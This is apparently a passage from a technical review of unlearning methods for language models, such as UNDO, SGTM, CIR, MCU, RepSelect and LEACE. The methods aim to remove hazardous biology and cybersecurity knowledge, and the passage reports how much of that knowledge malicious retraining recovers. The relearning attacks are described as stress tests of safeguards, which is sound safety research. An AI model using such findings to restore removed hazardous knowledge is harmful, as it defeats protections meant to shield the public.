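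Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, and the two safeguards worked well together. No combination of safeguards held up when the model was trained further on the texts and also given the relevant passage in the prompt.

The filter adds little compute only if a developer is about to train a model anyway. To filter the data of an existing model, the developer would have to repeat all of pre-training.

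### Distillation into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used it on models that had already gone through unlearning. The student started from random weights and could learn only from the teacher's outputs, so the suppressed knowledge mostly did not transfer. In the language and arithmetic experiments, such students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The protection also depended on the teacher's quality. On arithmetic, RMU left a model with only 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept, and distilling that model gave weaker protection than distilling better ones.

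Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha = 0$ the weights do not change, and with $\alpha = 1$ nothing of the old weights remains. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but requires more computation for the repair. At the strongest setting they tried, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

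UNDO's results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. On a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they trained the student too briefly, since the distillation text was only 0.015% of the size of the original pre-training data. The 60–80% figure comes from small artificial tasks, and it is unknown how much compute a large model would need for comparable durability.

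### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties of the weights that predict whether forgetting will last: the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and linear mode connectivity, which concerns whether the loss stays low along a straight line between them. They used these properties to develop regularisation methods, which add a term to the training objective, and achieved better resistance to relearning than earlier methods. The evidence comes from image classifiers, so it is not directly comparable with the results on hazardous biology.

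It is unclear what this implies for projection. In one set of OrthoGrad experiments on CIFAR-10, projection reduced the forget gradient to about 24% of its length on average when the classifier had to forget a class, and to 23% when it had to forget random images. Shorter steps keep the weights closer to the original, which would suggest weak resistance to relearning. But a projected method has to take more or longer steps to reach the same level of forgetting, so its weights could end up just as far from the original. An experiment would have to measure both how far the weights move and how easily the model relearns.

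*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses an approach similar to UNDO's weight-damaging step. It repeatedly mixes the weights with random ones during unlearning to slow relearning. Slower relearning is useful, but it can be misleading evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger retrained a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying a wide range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

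### Knowledge confined to removable weights

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Wybitul and colleagues used to separate biology from other subjects, was originally a removal method. After training, the developer sets the weights of the biology subnetwork to zero. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text each of several models needed before it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. Some of these models had been trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

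| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM was thus as durable as strict filtering and kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter had discarded. Part of its apparent advantage may come from its slightly worse general performance, which leaves more to relearn. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early to match its general loss, SGTM relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model in the later stages.

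The penalty was equivalent to about 5% or 6% of training computation, but SGTM tolerates labelling mistakes that would make a filter fail. In a test of removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the subnetwork, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about one million tokens of it. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed weights that already specialised in Spanish.

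These models are too small to answer WMDP questions meaningfully, so Shilov and colleagues measured prediction loss instead. Earlier and later work on larger models offers some support. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced a forerunner of the method, removed virology from a 700-million-parameter model. After retraining on virology data, the model's loss was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology text and 0.032 higher on general educational text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, in models of up to five billion parameters. It again finds that removal withstands malicious fine-tuning better than unlearning after training does.

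Like filtering, masking has to begin before the model has learned the subject, but it produces two models from a single training run, one with the knowledge and one without. A developer could give the first to approved researchers and release only the second. Li and colleagues proposed this division between users for dual-use knowledge.

### Teaching the knowledge again

No change to a model's weights can stop someone from teaching it the removed knowledge again. Even the models that never saw biology articles learned biology once they were trained on enough of them. At most, unlearning can make relearning as slow and expensive as learning is for a model that never had the knowledge.

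O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. Their longest tests took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, and note that creating WMDP's texts and questions cost more than $200,000. Texts with truly dangerous details might be even harder to assemble, because doing so would require rare expertise. It is not well understood how much of this text would be needed to restore a dangerous ability.

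## Updates confined to what is specific to the forget set

A retain-orthogonal update avoids the directions that retain texts use. A second family of methods finds the directions to avoid in the forget set itself. Sentences about dangerous viruses share features such as English grammar, basic biology and the pattern of a statement that ends in a name. These methods remove the shared directions from the forgetting update and apply the rest, which should be specific to individual facts.

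Sondej and Yang published the first of these methods, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), in September 2025. Xiao and colleagues followed with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) in May 2026. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) described a successor to CIR in June. These methods are designed mainly to make forgetting survive further training, whereas retain-orthogonal methods are designed to limit disruption.

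The formulas of the two families look alike. GPM and COP replace a layer's gradient $G$ with $G(I - VV^\top)$, where the columns of $V$ span the inputs to protect. CIR in effect uses

$$(I - UU^\top)\, G\, (I - VV^\top)$$

where $V$ holds the most common directions of the layer's inputs on forget texts, and $U$ holds those of the output-side gradients $\delta$. The two approaches can treat the same direction differently. A retain-orthogonal update may freely use a direction that is prominent in every forget text but absent from the retain set, while CIR avoids it. If a direction appears in one forget text and also in some retain texts, CIR may edit it, while a retain-orthogonal update leaves it alone.

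### Why related facts return together

The idea came from many failed attempts at unlearning. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, from June 2025, covers eight months and hundreds of small experiments. Almost every method raised the loss on the forget set, but further training typically restored accuracy almost immediately.

Sondej and Yang illustrate their diagnosis with a harmless fact. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, they computed the weight change that would make the model forget "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The cosine between the two was 0.84, which they describe as unlearning the second fact 84% as strongly as the first. The 84% figure is a first-order estimate, since they did not apply either change, and it assumes the two gradients are equally long. The cosine was 0.54 for the German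 version of the France sentence and only 0.04 for the Portuguese version. An ordinary forgetting step would therefore damage a different fact in similar words more than it would damage the same fact in another language.

A small example shows how this could make forgetting easy to reverse. Suppose a layer has three inputs and one output. The France sentence produces the input $(10, 1, 0)$ and the Spain sentence produces $(10, 0, 1)$, where the first entry represents everything they share. An ordinary forgetting step subtracts $0.01 \times (10, 1, 0)$ from the weights, which lowers the output by 1.01 on the France sentence and by 1.00 on the Spain sentence. Someone then trains the model on the Spain sentence alone until its output is back to normal. This adds about $0.0099 \times (10, 0, 1)$ to the weights, which also raises the output on the France sentence by 0.99. The training therefore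 reverses about 98% of the forgetting without using any text about France.

If the method first removes the shared direction, the forgetting step is a multiple of $(0, 1, 0)$. It can lower the output on the France sentence by the same 1.01 without affecting the Spain sentence. There is then no error on the Spain sentence, so training on it doesn't change the weights. However, the forgetting step has to move the weights about ten times as far.

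The shared-component explanation of relearning is that unlearning damages a component the model uses for many texts, and training on any of those texts repairs it. This would explain why Deeb and Roger could recover facts by retraining a model on other, independent facts.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, offer outside support, although the shared component in their experiments was mainly sentence form. They made a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and then asked it for their full names. Retraining on full-name questions about other authors restored more names than retraining on different questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the full-name questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none.

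Yoon and colleagues also reran earlier relearning tests with equal numbers of training steps. The advantage of closely related text largely disappeared, and in a Harry Potter test even filler text worked about as well as text about the books. Rewording the forget questions in varied sentence patterns before unlearning suppressed the recovery without any projection. However, most of this evidence comes from TOFU, whose facts the model learned through fine-tuning.

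### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

CIR edits the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately and hold much of its factual knowledge. It runs the forget texts through the model and records each block's inputs $x$ and output gradients $\delta$. It then computes their mean $m$ and their principal components $v_k$, and removes both from every vector:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert^2}\, m, \qquad x_{\text{pure}} = x' - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (x' \cdot v_k)\, v_k$$

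The same formula purifies $\delta$. Sondej and Yang chose 24 components for the inputs and 36 for the gradients, though anything from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. The product of the two purified vectors replaces the ordinary gradient. Because the components drift as the weights change, CIR recomputes them after each pass through the forget set.

The method treats directions that appear in many forget texts as irrelevant, because they are unlikely to be specific to any one fact. The components could be computed from any collection of text, but those from the forget set gave the best results.

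Sondej and Yang considered filtering whole weight updates, as A-GEM does, and concluded that filtering the two factors is more precise. In a demonstration with the France sentence, they used a fact about Italy to predict which parts of the update would do harm. When they masked individual weights, the damage to the Spain fact was 33% of the effect on a reworded France fact, compared with 5% when they masked whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. The demonstration covers only one fact and part of one matrix, and masking individual weights is cruder than A-GEM's projection, so the result is only weak evidence against projecting full gradients.

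CIR works with any forgetting loss. Sondej and Yang paired it with one of their own, the MLP-breaking loss, which pushes the output $h$ of each MLP block towards a right angle with its original value $h_0$:

$$\ell_f = \frac{\max(0,\; h \cdot h_0)}{\text{average } \lVert h_0 \rVert^2}$$

A retain loss keeps the hidden states for ordinary web text on biology or computing close to their original values.

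The researchers tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, and stated the fact behind each question in three short sentences. The final comparison used 80% of these questions and followed Deeb and Roger's held-out design. The researchers unlearned all the facts behind those questions, retrained the model on four-fifths of those facts for 100 passes, and tested it on the rest. They stopped CIR once the loss on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. They allowed the baselines a 3% rise because at 0.1% none of them lowered accuracy by more than one point.

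After retraining, the drop in biology accuracy was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best baseline, circuit breaking. For cybersecurity the factor was 30. An earlier abstract by Sondej and Yang gave factors of 30 for biology and 6 for cybersecurity. These ratios are less precise than they look because the baselines' lasting effect was so small. Xiao and colleagues later measured a lasting drop of about 34 points for CIR on biology. If the original drop was similar, a factor of 80 means that circuit breaking lowered accuracy by less than half a point, and a tiny difference in that amount would greatly change the factor.

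### Does only non-disruptive forgetting last?

Sondej and Yang also looked at 50 unlearning runs on the cybersecurity facts and split each run at the point where the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining restored accuracy at most to its level at that point, so forgetting from the earlier, non-disruptive phase lasted. Forgetting from the later phase was usually reversible. They suggest this explains the poor durability of unlearning in Deeb and Roger's experiments, which allowed far more disruption.

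The evidence for a general threshold is thin. All 50 runs used variants of CIR on one model and one subject, and Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% figure by trial and error as the highest value for which the pattern held. Later measurements conflict with it. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests of CIR on cybersecurity, the model's WikiText loss had risen by only 0.01%, so the forgetting should have lasted, yet retraining raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9%. The two measurements are not exactly comparable, because Sondej and Yang defined the threshold using a different retain text.

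RepSelect's results also conflict with the threshold, but in the opposite direction. Sondej and colleagues varied the allowed disruption over a hundredfold range, and each increase produced more forgetting that survived retraining. The two loosest settings also reduced general knowledge, lowering MMLU accuracy from 71% to 61% and 49%. Low disruption and durable forgetting may often occur together because both depend on avoiding shared directions, but disruption alone does not reliably predict whether forgetting will last.

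### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues measured where unlearning changes a model and which changes retraining reverses. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be an activation in the original model, after unlearning and after retraining. For each principal component $v_k$ of the original activations, the share of the change that retraining undoes is

$$R_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

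After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, most of the change was along the leading components. Retraining often undid more than 90% of that change, but it undid a much smaller share of the change along the minor components. The pattern was the same for several other forgetting losses and for low-rank adapters.

Their theory predicts

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r$ equals 3 for a leading component, retraining recovers 95% of the change along it. A component with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3%. It also reaches 95%, however, if retraining lasts a hundred times as long. The formula therefore describes slow recovery, which is different from removal. Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument that longer training may not help,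 because minor components vary from one text to the next and the gradients of related texts cancel out along them.

The derivation assumes that activations change linearly with the weights, as in the neural tangent kernel regime, and that a training step on one text shifts the activations of every other text in nearly the same way. Real models satisfy neither condition exactly. The argument is also incomplete because it shows only that retraining gradients are larger along the leading components. The changes that retraining has to undo are also larger there, so larger gradients alone do not imply that retraining undoes a greater share of them.

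A second argument, which Xiao and colleagues use to explain CIR, avoids this gap. It treats the retraining loss as a fixed bowl with its lowest point at the original weights. Let $\alpha_i$ be the average squared size of a layer's inputs along direction $i$, and $\beta_j$ the same quantity for its output gradients along direction $j$. The curvature for that pair of directions is then roughly $\alpha_i\beta_j$, and after $T_r$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of the unlearning change that remains is

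$$(1 - \eta\,\alpha_i \beta_j)^{T_r}$$

This also shows why CIR filters both factors. If it removes the main directions on both sides, and the remaining directions on each side are a hundredth as strong, the curvature falls by a factor of 10,000. This holds only if the main directions of the retraining text match those that CIR removed from the forget text.

MCU applies the projection inside the forgetting loss. Before unlearning starts, it computes the mean and the leading components of the activations on which the loss acts. Let $P_\perp$ remove them. The MLP-breaking loss then becomes

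$$\ell_f = \frac{\max\left(0,\; P_\perp h \cdot P_\perp h_0\right)}{\lVert P_\perp h_0 \rVert^2}$$

A change along a leading component no longer lowers the loss, so training has to lower it by changing the minor ones. CIR instead computes an ordinary loss and filters the resulting update. With MCU, the gradient at the activation lies entirely in the minor directions, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting weight change is not necessarily confined to them.

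They tested MCU alone and together with CIR. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy on held-out facts, first after unlearning and then after retraining. "Years" is Deeb and Roger's set of dated twentieth-century events. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older technique, computes each forgetting step at weights shifted slightly to make forgetting harder.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
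|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP-breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP-breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP-breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
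| MLP-breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |
| MLP-breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. With the MLP-breaking loss, adding MCU alone lowered cybersecurity accuracy after retraining by about four points, while adding CIR alone lowered it by almost nineteen. CIR's benefit also depends on the loss. When CIR was combined with RMU, cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 50.5%, not far below the original 57.6%.

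Random guessing scores 25%, so part of the rise from 20.2% to 37.2% only brought the model back to chance. Measured by score above chance, 37% of the original cybersecurity knowledge was available after retraining with CIR, and 20% when MCU was added. For biology, the figures were 12% and 4%.

Because the two versions started retraining from different accuracies, Xiao and colleagues also compared models that had forgotten equally well. On cybersecurity, retraining raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% for the CIR model and from 23.9% to 32.6% for the model with MCU. On biology, accuracy after retraining was 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it. Another test replaced MCU's leading components with the same number of middle-ranked or random directions. Cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 36.9% with the middle-ranked directions and 37.6% with the random ones, about the same as without MCU.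 This test is the best evidence that the leading directions matter, because it kept everything else in the method the same.

MCU compares less favourably with SAM. CIR with SAM ended at 28.5% on cybersecurity, three points better than CIR with MCU, although it raised the WikiText loss slightly more. Xiao and colleagues report this result in an appendix, not in their main table. MCU did better on the other two datasets.

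In their own measurements, CIR still changed mainly the leading components of the MLP outputs, yet much less knowledge returned than without it. This is not a contradiction, because CIR filters a block's inputs and output gradients, which are different vectors from its outputs. But the location of the changes within the outputs cannot be the whole reason forgetting lasts.

### RepSelect

RepSelect replaces the projections of CIR with a softer filter and makes a single update. It first trains a low-rank adapter on the forget set, so that the model fully displays the knowledge or behaviour it is to forget. With the adapter active, it adds up the forgetting gradient over the whole forget set. The singular value decomposition of this weight gradient supplies input directions $v_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$, and RepSelect damps the strongest 512:

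$$x' = x - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(x \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 strengths. If three directions have strengths 100, 10 and 1, the filter keeps 1%, 10% and 100% of the input along them. RepSelect filters the output side the same way, so a component of strength $\lambda_i$ ends up with strength $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i$. The three strengths become 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which reverses their order. Directions outside the top 512 do not change.

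Sondej and colleagues then measured how much of each update lies in the top 50 directions of forget-set activations, as a share of the update's squared length within a larger set of leading directions (400 in most of their tables). On Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 33–41% for the baselines, 34% for ordinary retraining, and about 6% for RepSelect. An update spread evenly over 400 directions would have a share of 12.5%, so RepSelect uses the top directions about half as much as an even spread would. These percentages exclude the part of each update that lies outside the larger set.

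They also prove that, if retraining moves the weights in proportion to the original forget gradient, the share of its squared length outside the top $k$ directions is

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If unlearning stayed strictly outside those directions, only this share of the retraining could interfere with it. But retraining starts from the unlearned model, where the gradient is different and may point towards repairing whatever unlearning damaged. Retraining might also make an answer more likely through directions that unlearning never touched. The result explains why the two updates overlap little, but it does not guarantee that the knowledge stays hidden.

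A more direct experiment confined the forgetting update to one band of directions at a time. Lower-variance bands produced more forgetting at first, and retraining reversed less of it. The exception was the removal of an abusive tendency from a Qwen model, where high-variance bands produced more forgetting at first, though it was less durable.

### RepSelect's results after retraining

The main comparison covered three models and five forget sets: WMDP's biology questions, WMDP's cybersecurity questions, facts about real people, descriptions of animal abuse, and sycophancy (flattering users). Every method had to keep the edited model's predictions on Wikipedia text within a fixed distance of the original model's. The score is the highest average per-token probability that a model gives to the unwanted answer during ten passes of retraining on related examples.

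In each of the 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five baselines did, with a median of 10. As with CIR, the ratio is large partly because the baselines lowered the probability so little within the disruption limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original model gave the correct biology answers a probability of 16.8% after retraining. NPO reduced this by 2 points, to 14.8%, and RepSelect by 13 points, to 3.8%. RepSelect lowered the model's MMLU score from 64.0% to 63.8%.

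The ratio can also make a modest effect look large. For the animal-abuse texts, the original Llama model gave harmful responses a probability of 15.6%. RepSelect reduced this to 12.8%, but retraining raised it to 17.8%, above the original level. RepSelect still counts as better than the baselines on these texts because retraining raised their scores even further.

RepSelect also resisted other attempts to recover the biology knowledge. Its answer probability was 2.0% before any test and 1.9% or 2.0% after the weights were rounded to four or eight bits. Training on general biology or Wikipedia text raised it to no more than 2.1%. Training only along the directions that RepSelect had left undamped, a test tailored to the method, raised it to 2.7%. Ordinary retraining on related facts remained the strongest test, at 3.8%. With five related questions and answers in the prompt, the RepSelect model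 scored 0.1%, compared with 51.7% for the original model and 14.8% for the best baseline.

Sondej and colleagues also asked the models to write answers freely. Again after retraining, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the output was 28.3% for the original model, 25.2% for the best baseline and 16.9% for RepSelect. This result is useful because a model could assign a low probability to one exact wording and still give the correct answer in different words. The 16.9% may include many ordinary words.

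### Which directions are specific to the forget set?

RepSelect's explanation depends on the claim that the top directions are shared with the retain set while lower ones are specific to the forget set. The paper's measurements support only part of this claim. The table covers one layer of Llama 3.1 8B on the biology data. Its first two columns show how much of each dataset's variance lies along each group of directions, and the last column gives the second column's average per direction.

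| Directions, strongest first | Forget variance | Retain variance | Forget-to-retain ratio | Retain variance per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 | 0.45% |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 | 0.18% |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 | 0.09% |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 | 0.05% |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 | 0.04% |

The falling ratio suggests that the top directions are the most specific to the forget set, although Sondej and colleagues cite it as evidence that the lower directions are specific to it. A ratio of 4.3 means that the top ten directions account for a much larger share of the variance in forget text than in retain text. For lower directions, the ratio moves towards 1, where a direction is equally important to both. The directions beyond the first 400 account for 35% of the forget variance and 72% of the retain variance, so they are relatively more typical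 of retain text.

A second measurement gave consistent results. In three models with one to eight billion weights, forget sentences activated the ten highest-variance directions 1.06 to 2.20 times as strongly as retain sentences did. They activated the ten lowest-variance directions analysed only 0.33 to 0.88 times as strongly.

The last column does support the claim about disruption. Each top direction carries far more retain variance than each lower one, so a change of the same size along a top direction disturbs retain text more. A direction can be characteristic of the forget set and still matter to other text.

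Sondej and colleagues also tried to interpret the directions. The top ones corresponded to words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", along with common words such as "the". The sentences that ranked highest along lower directions stated narrow facts. But the ranking included only forget sentences, so it cannot show whether retain text also has components along those directions.

The results make more sense if "specific" means specific to one fact rather than to the whole forget set. A direction that represents "virus" separates hazardous biology from most other text, but it doesn't separate one fact about viruses from another. Related facts share that direction, so retraining on some of them can restore it for the rest. Some top directions may also reflect style instead of subject, since the forget set consists of short generated statements and the retain set of ordinary web pages. This would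 fit Yoon and colleagues' results on sentence form. On either account, forgetting is reversible because the forget facts share directions with each other and with the text used for retraining. Disruption is explained by directions shared with the retain set, which need not be the same ones.

### Directions from the retain set

The variant of RepSelect that its authors now recommend computes the directions from the retain set. It also divides by $\lambda_i^2$ instead of $\lambda_i$. The reason comes from a standard optimisation problem: find the weight change that lowers the forgetting loss most while limiting its second-order effect on retain text. If $g$ is the gradient of the forgetting loss and $H$ is the curvature of the retain loss, the solution is a step against $H^{-1}g$. For a single layer, Sondej and colleagues approximate this as

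$$\Delta W \propto -\,\Sigma_g^{-1}\, G\, \Sigma_a^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how retain text varies in the layer's inputs and output gradients. The squared strengths of the retain gradient serve as estimates of these variances.

This is close to a retain-orthogonal update. If the forgetting gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the retain curvature is 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the formula gives a step proportional to $(0.03, 4)$, while projecting out the first direction gives $(0, 4)$. The recommended variant damps a protected direction according to how much retain text depends on it, whereas projection removes it completely. The variant also acts on both sides of the weight matrix and targets the second-order damage that a first-order guarantee does not cover.

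In tests without the adapter step, the new variant did better on the three forget sets outside WMDP, for all three models. On facts about real people, for example, a Qwen model's answer probability after retraining was 23.8% with directions from the retain set and 37.5% with directions from the forget set, both with division by $\lambda_i^2$. On the WMDP sets, the two were within 0.8 points of each other. With division by $\lambda_i$ instead, the forget set tended to be the better source of directions.

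Forgetting can evidently be durable even when a method doesn't take its directions from the forget set. That weakens the contrast between the two families, but it doesn't show that existing retain-orthogonal methods are durable. None of the three papers tested OrthoGrad, GU or COP in its relearning experiments. The 4-to-40-fold result also comes from the older variant, because all the main experiments used directions from the forget set.

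### Small forget sets and limited tests

All the WMDP experiments used a few hundred facts. CIR and MCU used 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, and RepSelect used 189 and 298. The forget sets restated every fact in the test, so the experiments do not show whether forgetting extends to dangerous facts missing from the forget set. A selective update seems less likely to remove those facts than a broad one, because it avoids what related facts have in common. RMU's broader effect damaged knowledge of virology, but it also lowered scores on questions outside the public set.

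Sondej and Yang estimate that covering biology and cybersecurity properly would therefore take a list with orders of magnitude more facts, which experts would have to write and could not safely publish. The texts also need to contain very little extra harmless context, because it made unlearning more disruptive. Using more than three sentences per question also made it worse.

The models were small by current standards. Most had eight or nine billion weights. The largest, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has 15.7 billion and uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. Xiao and colleagues found that MCU also reduced recovery on Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models of similar size. RepSelect's prompting tests and its first tailored retraining test covered two models and two forget sets. Its rounding, general-text and second tailored retraining tests covered only Llama and the biology forget set.

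It is also unclear how much these methods damage neighbouring subjects. All three papers track loss or predictions on Wikipedia text, and those on MCU and RepSelect also report overall MMLU scores, but these broad measures can miss the loss of a subject such as virology. Sondej and colleagues also tested RepSelect on ordinary biology web pages and found that it barely changed how well the model continued a passage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) shows why general text is not enough, by measuring how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the loss to individual weights. For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, the change was 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on legitimate text from the same fields and 0.2% on general text.

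Ataee and Triantafillou compared twelve unlearning methods, but not CIR, MCU or RepSelect. Xiao and colleagues' tests of CIR are the closest to an independent check, and they confirm a large benefit, though one far from complete on cybersecurity. The RepSelect paper does not compare RepSelect with CIR or MCU. For each method, it averages the ten best of 30 tuning trials, selected by the same score it reports, but the ranking also held for the median trial.

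The relearning tests were also short. RepSelect's biology test made ten passes over 282 sentences. Sondej and colleagues tuned the learning rate so that recovery levelled off within those ten passes, but retraining on a larger and more varied collection, such as the 300 million tokens of biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used, might recover more. The held-out sets for CIR and MCU contained only a few dozen questions, and some answers were guessable. Sondej and Yang found that, among the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, the longest option was correct 52% of the time. None of the three papers compares the recovery with that of a model that never had the facts.

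## Projections applied to the model's activations

The methods described so far use a subspace to shape how training changes the weights, and the finished model then runs like any other. A projection can instead act on the model's activations every time it runs, deleting the part of them that lies in a chosen subspace. Take a layer with weights $W$ and a subspace with orthonormal basis $V$. The two uses of the projection have opposite effects on inputs from that subspace:

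$$\left(W + \Delta W(I - VV^\top)\right)V = WV, \qquad W(I - VV^\top)\,V = 0$$

Projecting a subspace out of the weight update preserves the layer's response to inputs in that subspace, while projecting it out of the activations deletes that response. Suppose $W = (2, 3)$ and $V$ is the first direction. If the update is projected, it can change only the 3. If the activation $(1, 1)$ is projected instead, it loses its first entry and the layer's output falls from 5 to 3. The subspace projected out of the activations should therefore contain what the model should lose, whereas the subspace used for retain-orthogonal updates should contain what the model should keep.

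### Linear concept erasure

Projecting activations has an exact theory, which comes largely from research on fairness. A company might want a model that screens job applications to ignore gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict a concept such as gender from the model's vectors, then removes the directions the classifier uses. A new classifier can often still predict the concept from other directions, so INLP repeats the procedure until no linear classifier beats guessing. After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

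In *LEACE* (2023), removing a concept succeeds if the vectors are linearly guarded, meaning that for any convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess. The paper proves that this holds if and only if the vectors have the same average with the concept as without it. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a linear predictor and a convex loss, the average loss on each group is at least the loss at that group's average vector. If both groups have the same average vector, the predictor can do no better than always guessing its output at that vector.

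Deleting one direction, the difference between the two averages, is therefore enough for a yes-or-no concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single such projection hid gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other word vectors less.

The LEACE method deletes the concept while changing the vectors as little as possible on average:

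$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, and $W^+$ reverses the rescaling. $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept after whitening. Suppose the vectors have two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If only the first entry correlates with the concept, an orthogonal projection sets it to zero. LEACE replaces it with half the second entry, which is the best linear estimate of the first entry from the second.

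*MidSteer* (2026) proves that using activation steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE in which the data need no whitening.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept. After INLP had reduced linear accuracy to chance, a small neural network recovered gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Suppose, for example, that an activation is 2 or −2 with equal probability when the concept is present, and 1 or −1 with equal probability when it is absent. Both averages are zero, so the concept is linearly guarded, but a nonlinear classifier can detect it from the activation's absolute value.

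A language model's later layers are nonlinear too. A layer that computes the absolute value turns these activations into 2 and 1, from which the next layer can read the concept linearly. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn. Each projection is fitted to activations that have already passed through the earlier projections. This removes the linear trace at each layer's input, but information can still travel between layers in nonlinear form. The paper leaves open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

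Erasure can also damage useful information that correlates with the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues erased the difference between African American and Standard American English from a classifier that labelled tweets as happy or sad. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The classifier had probably used dialect as a clue, which explains part of the fall. But 67% is well below the 75% in the balanced case, so the erasure probably removed information about sentiment too.

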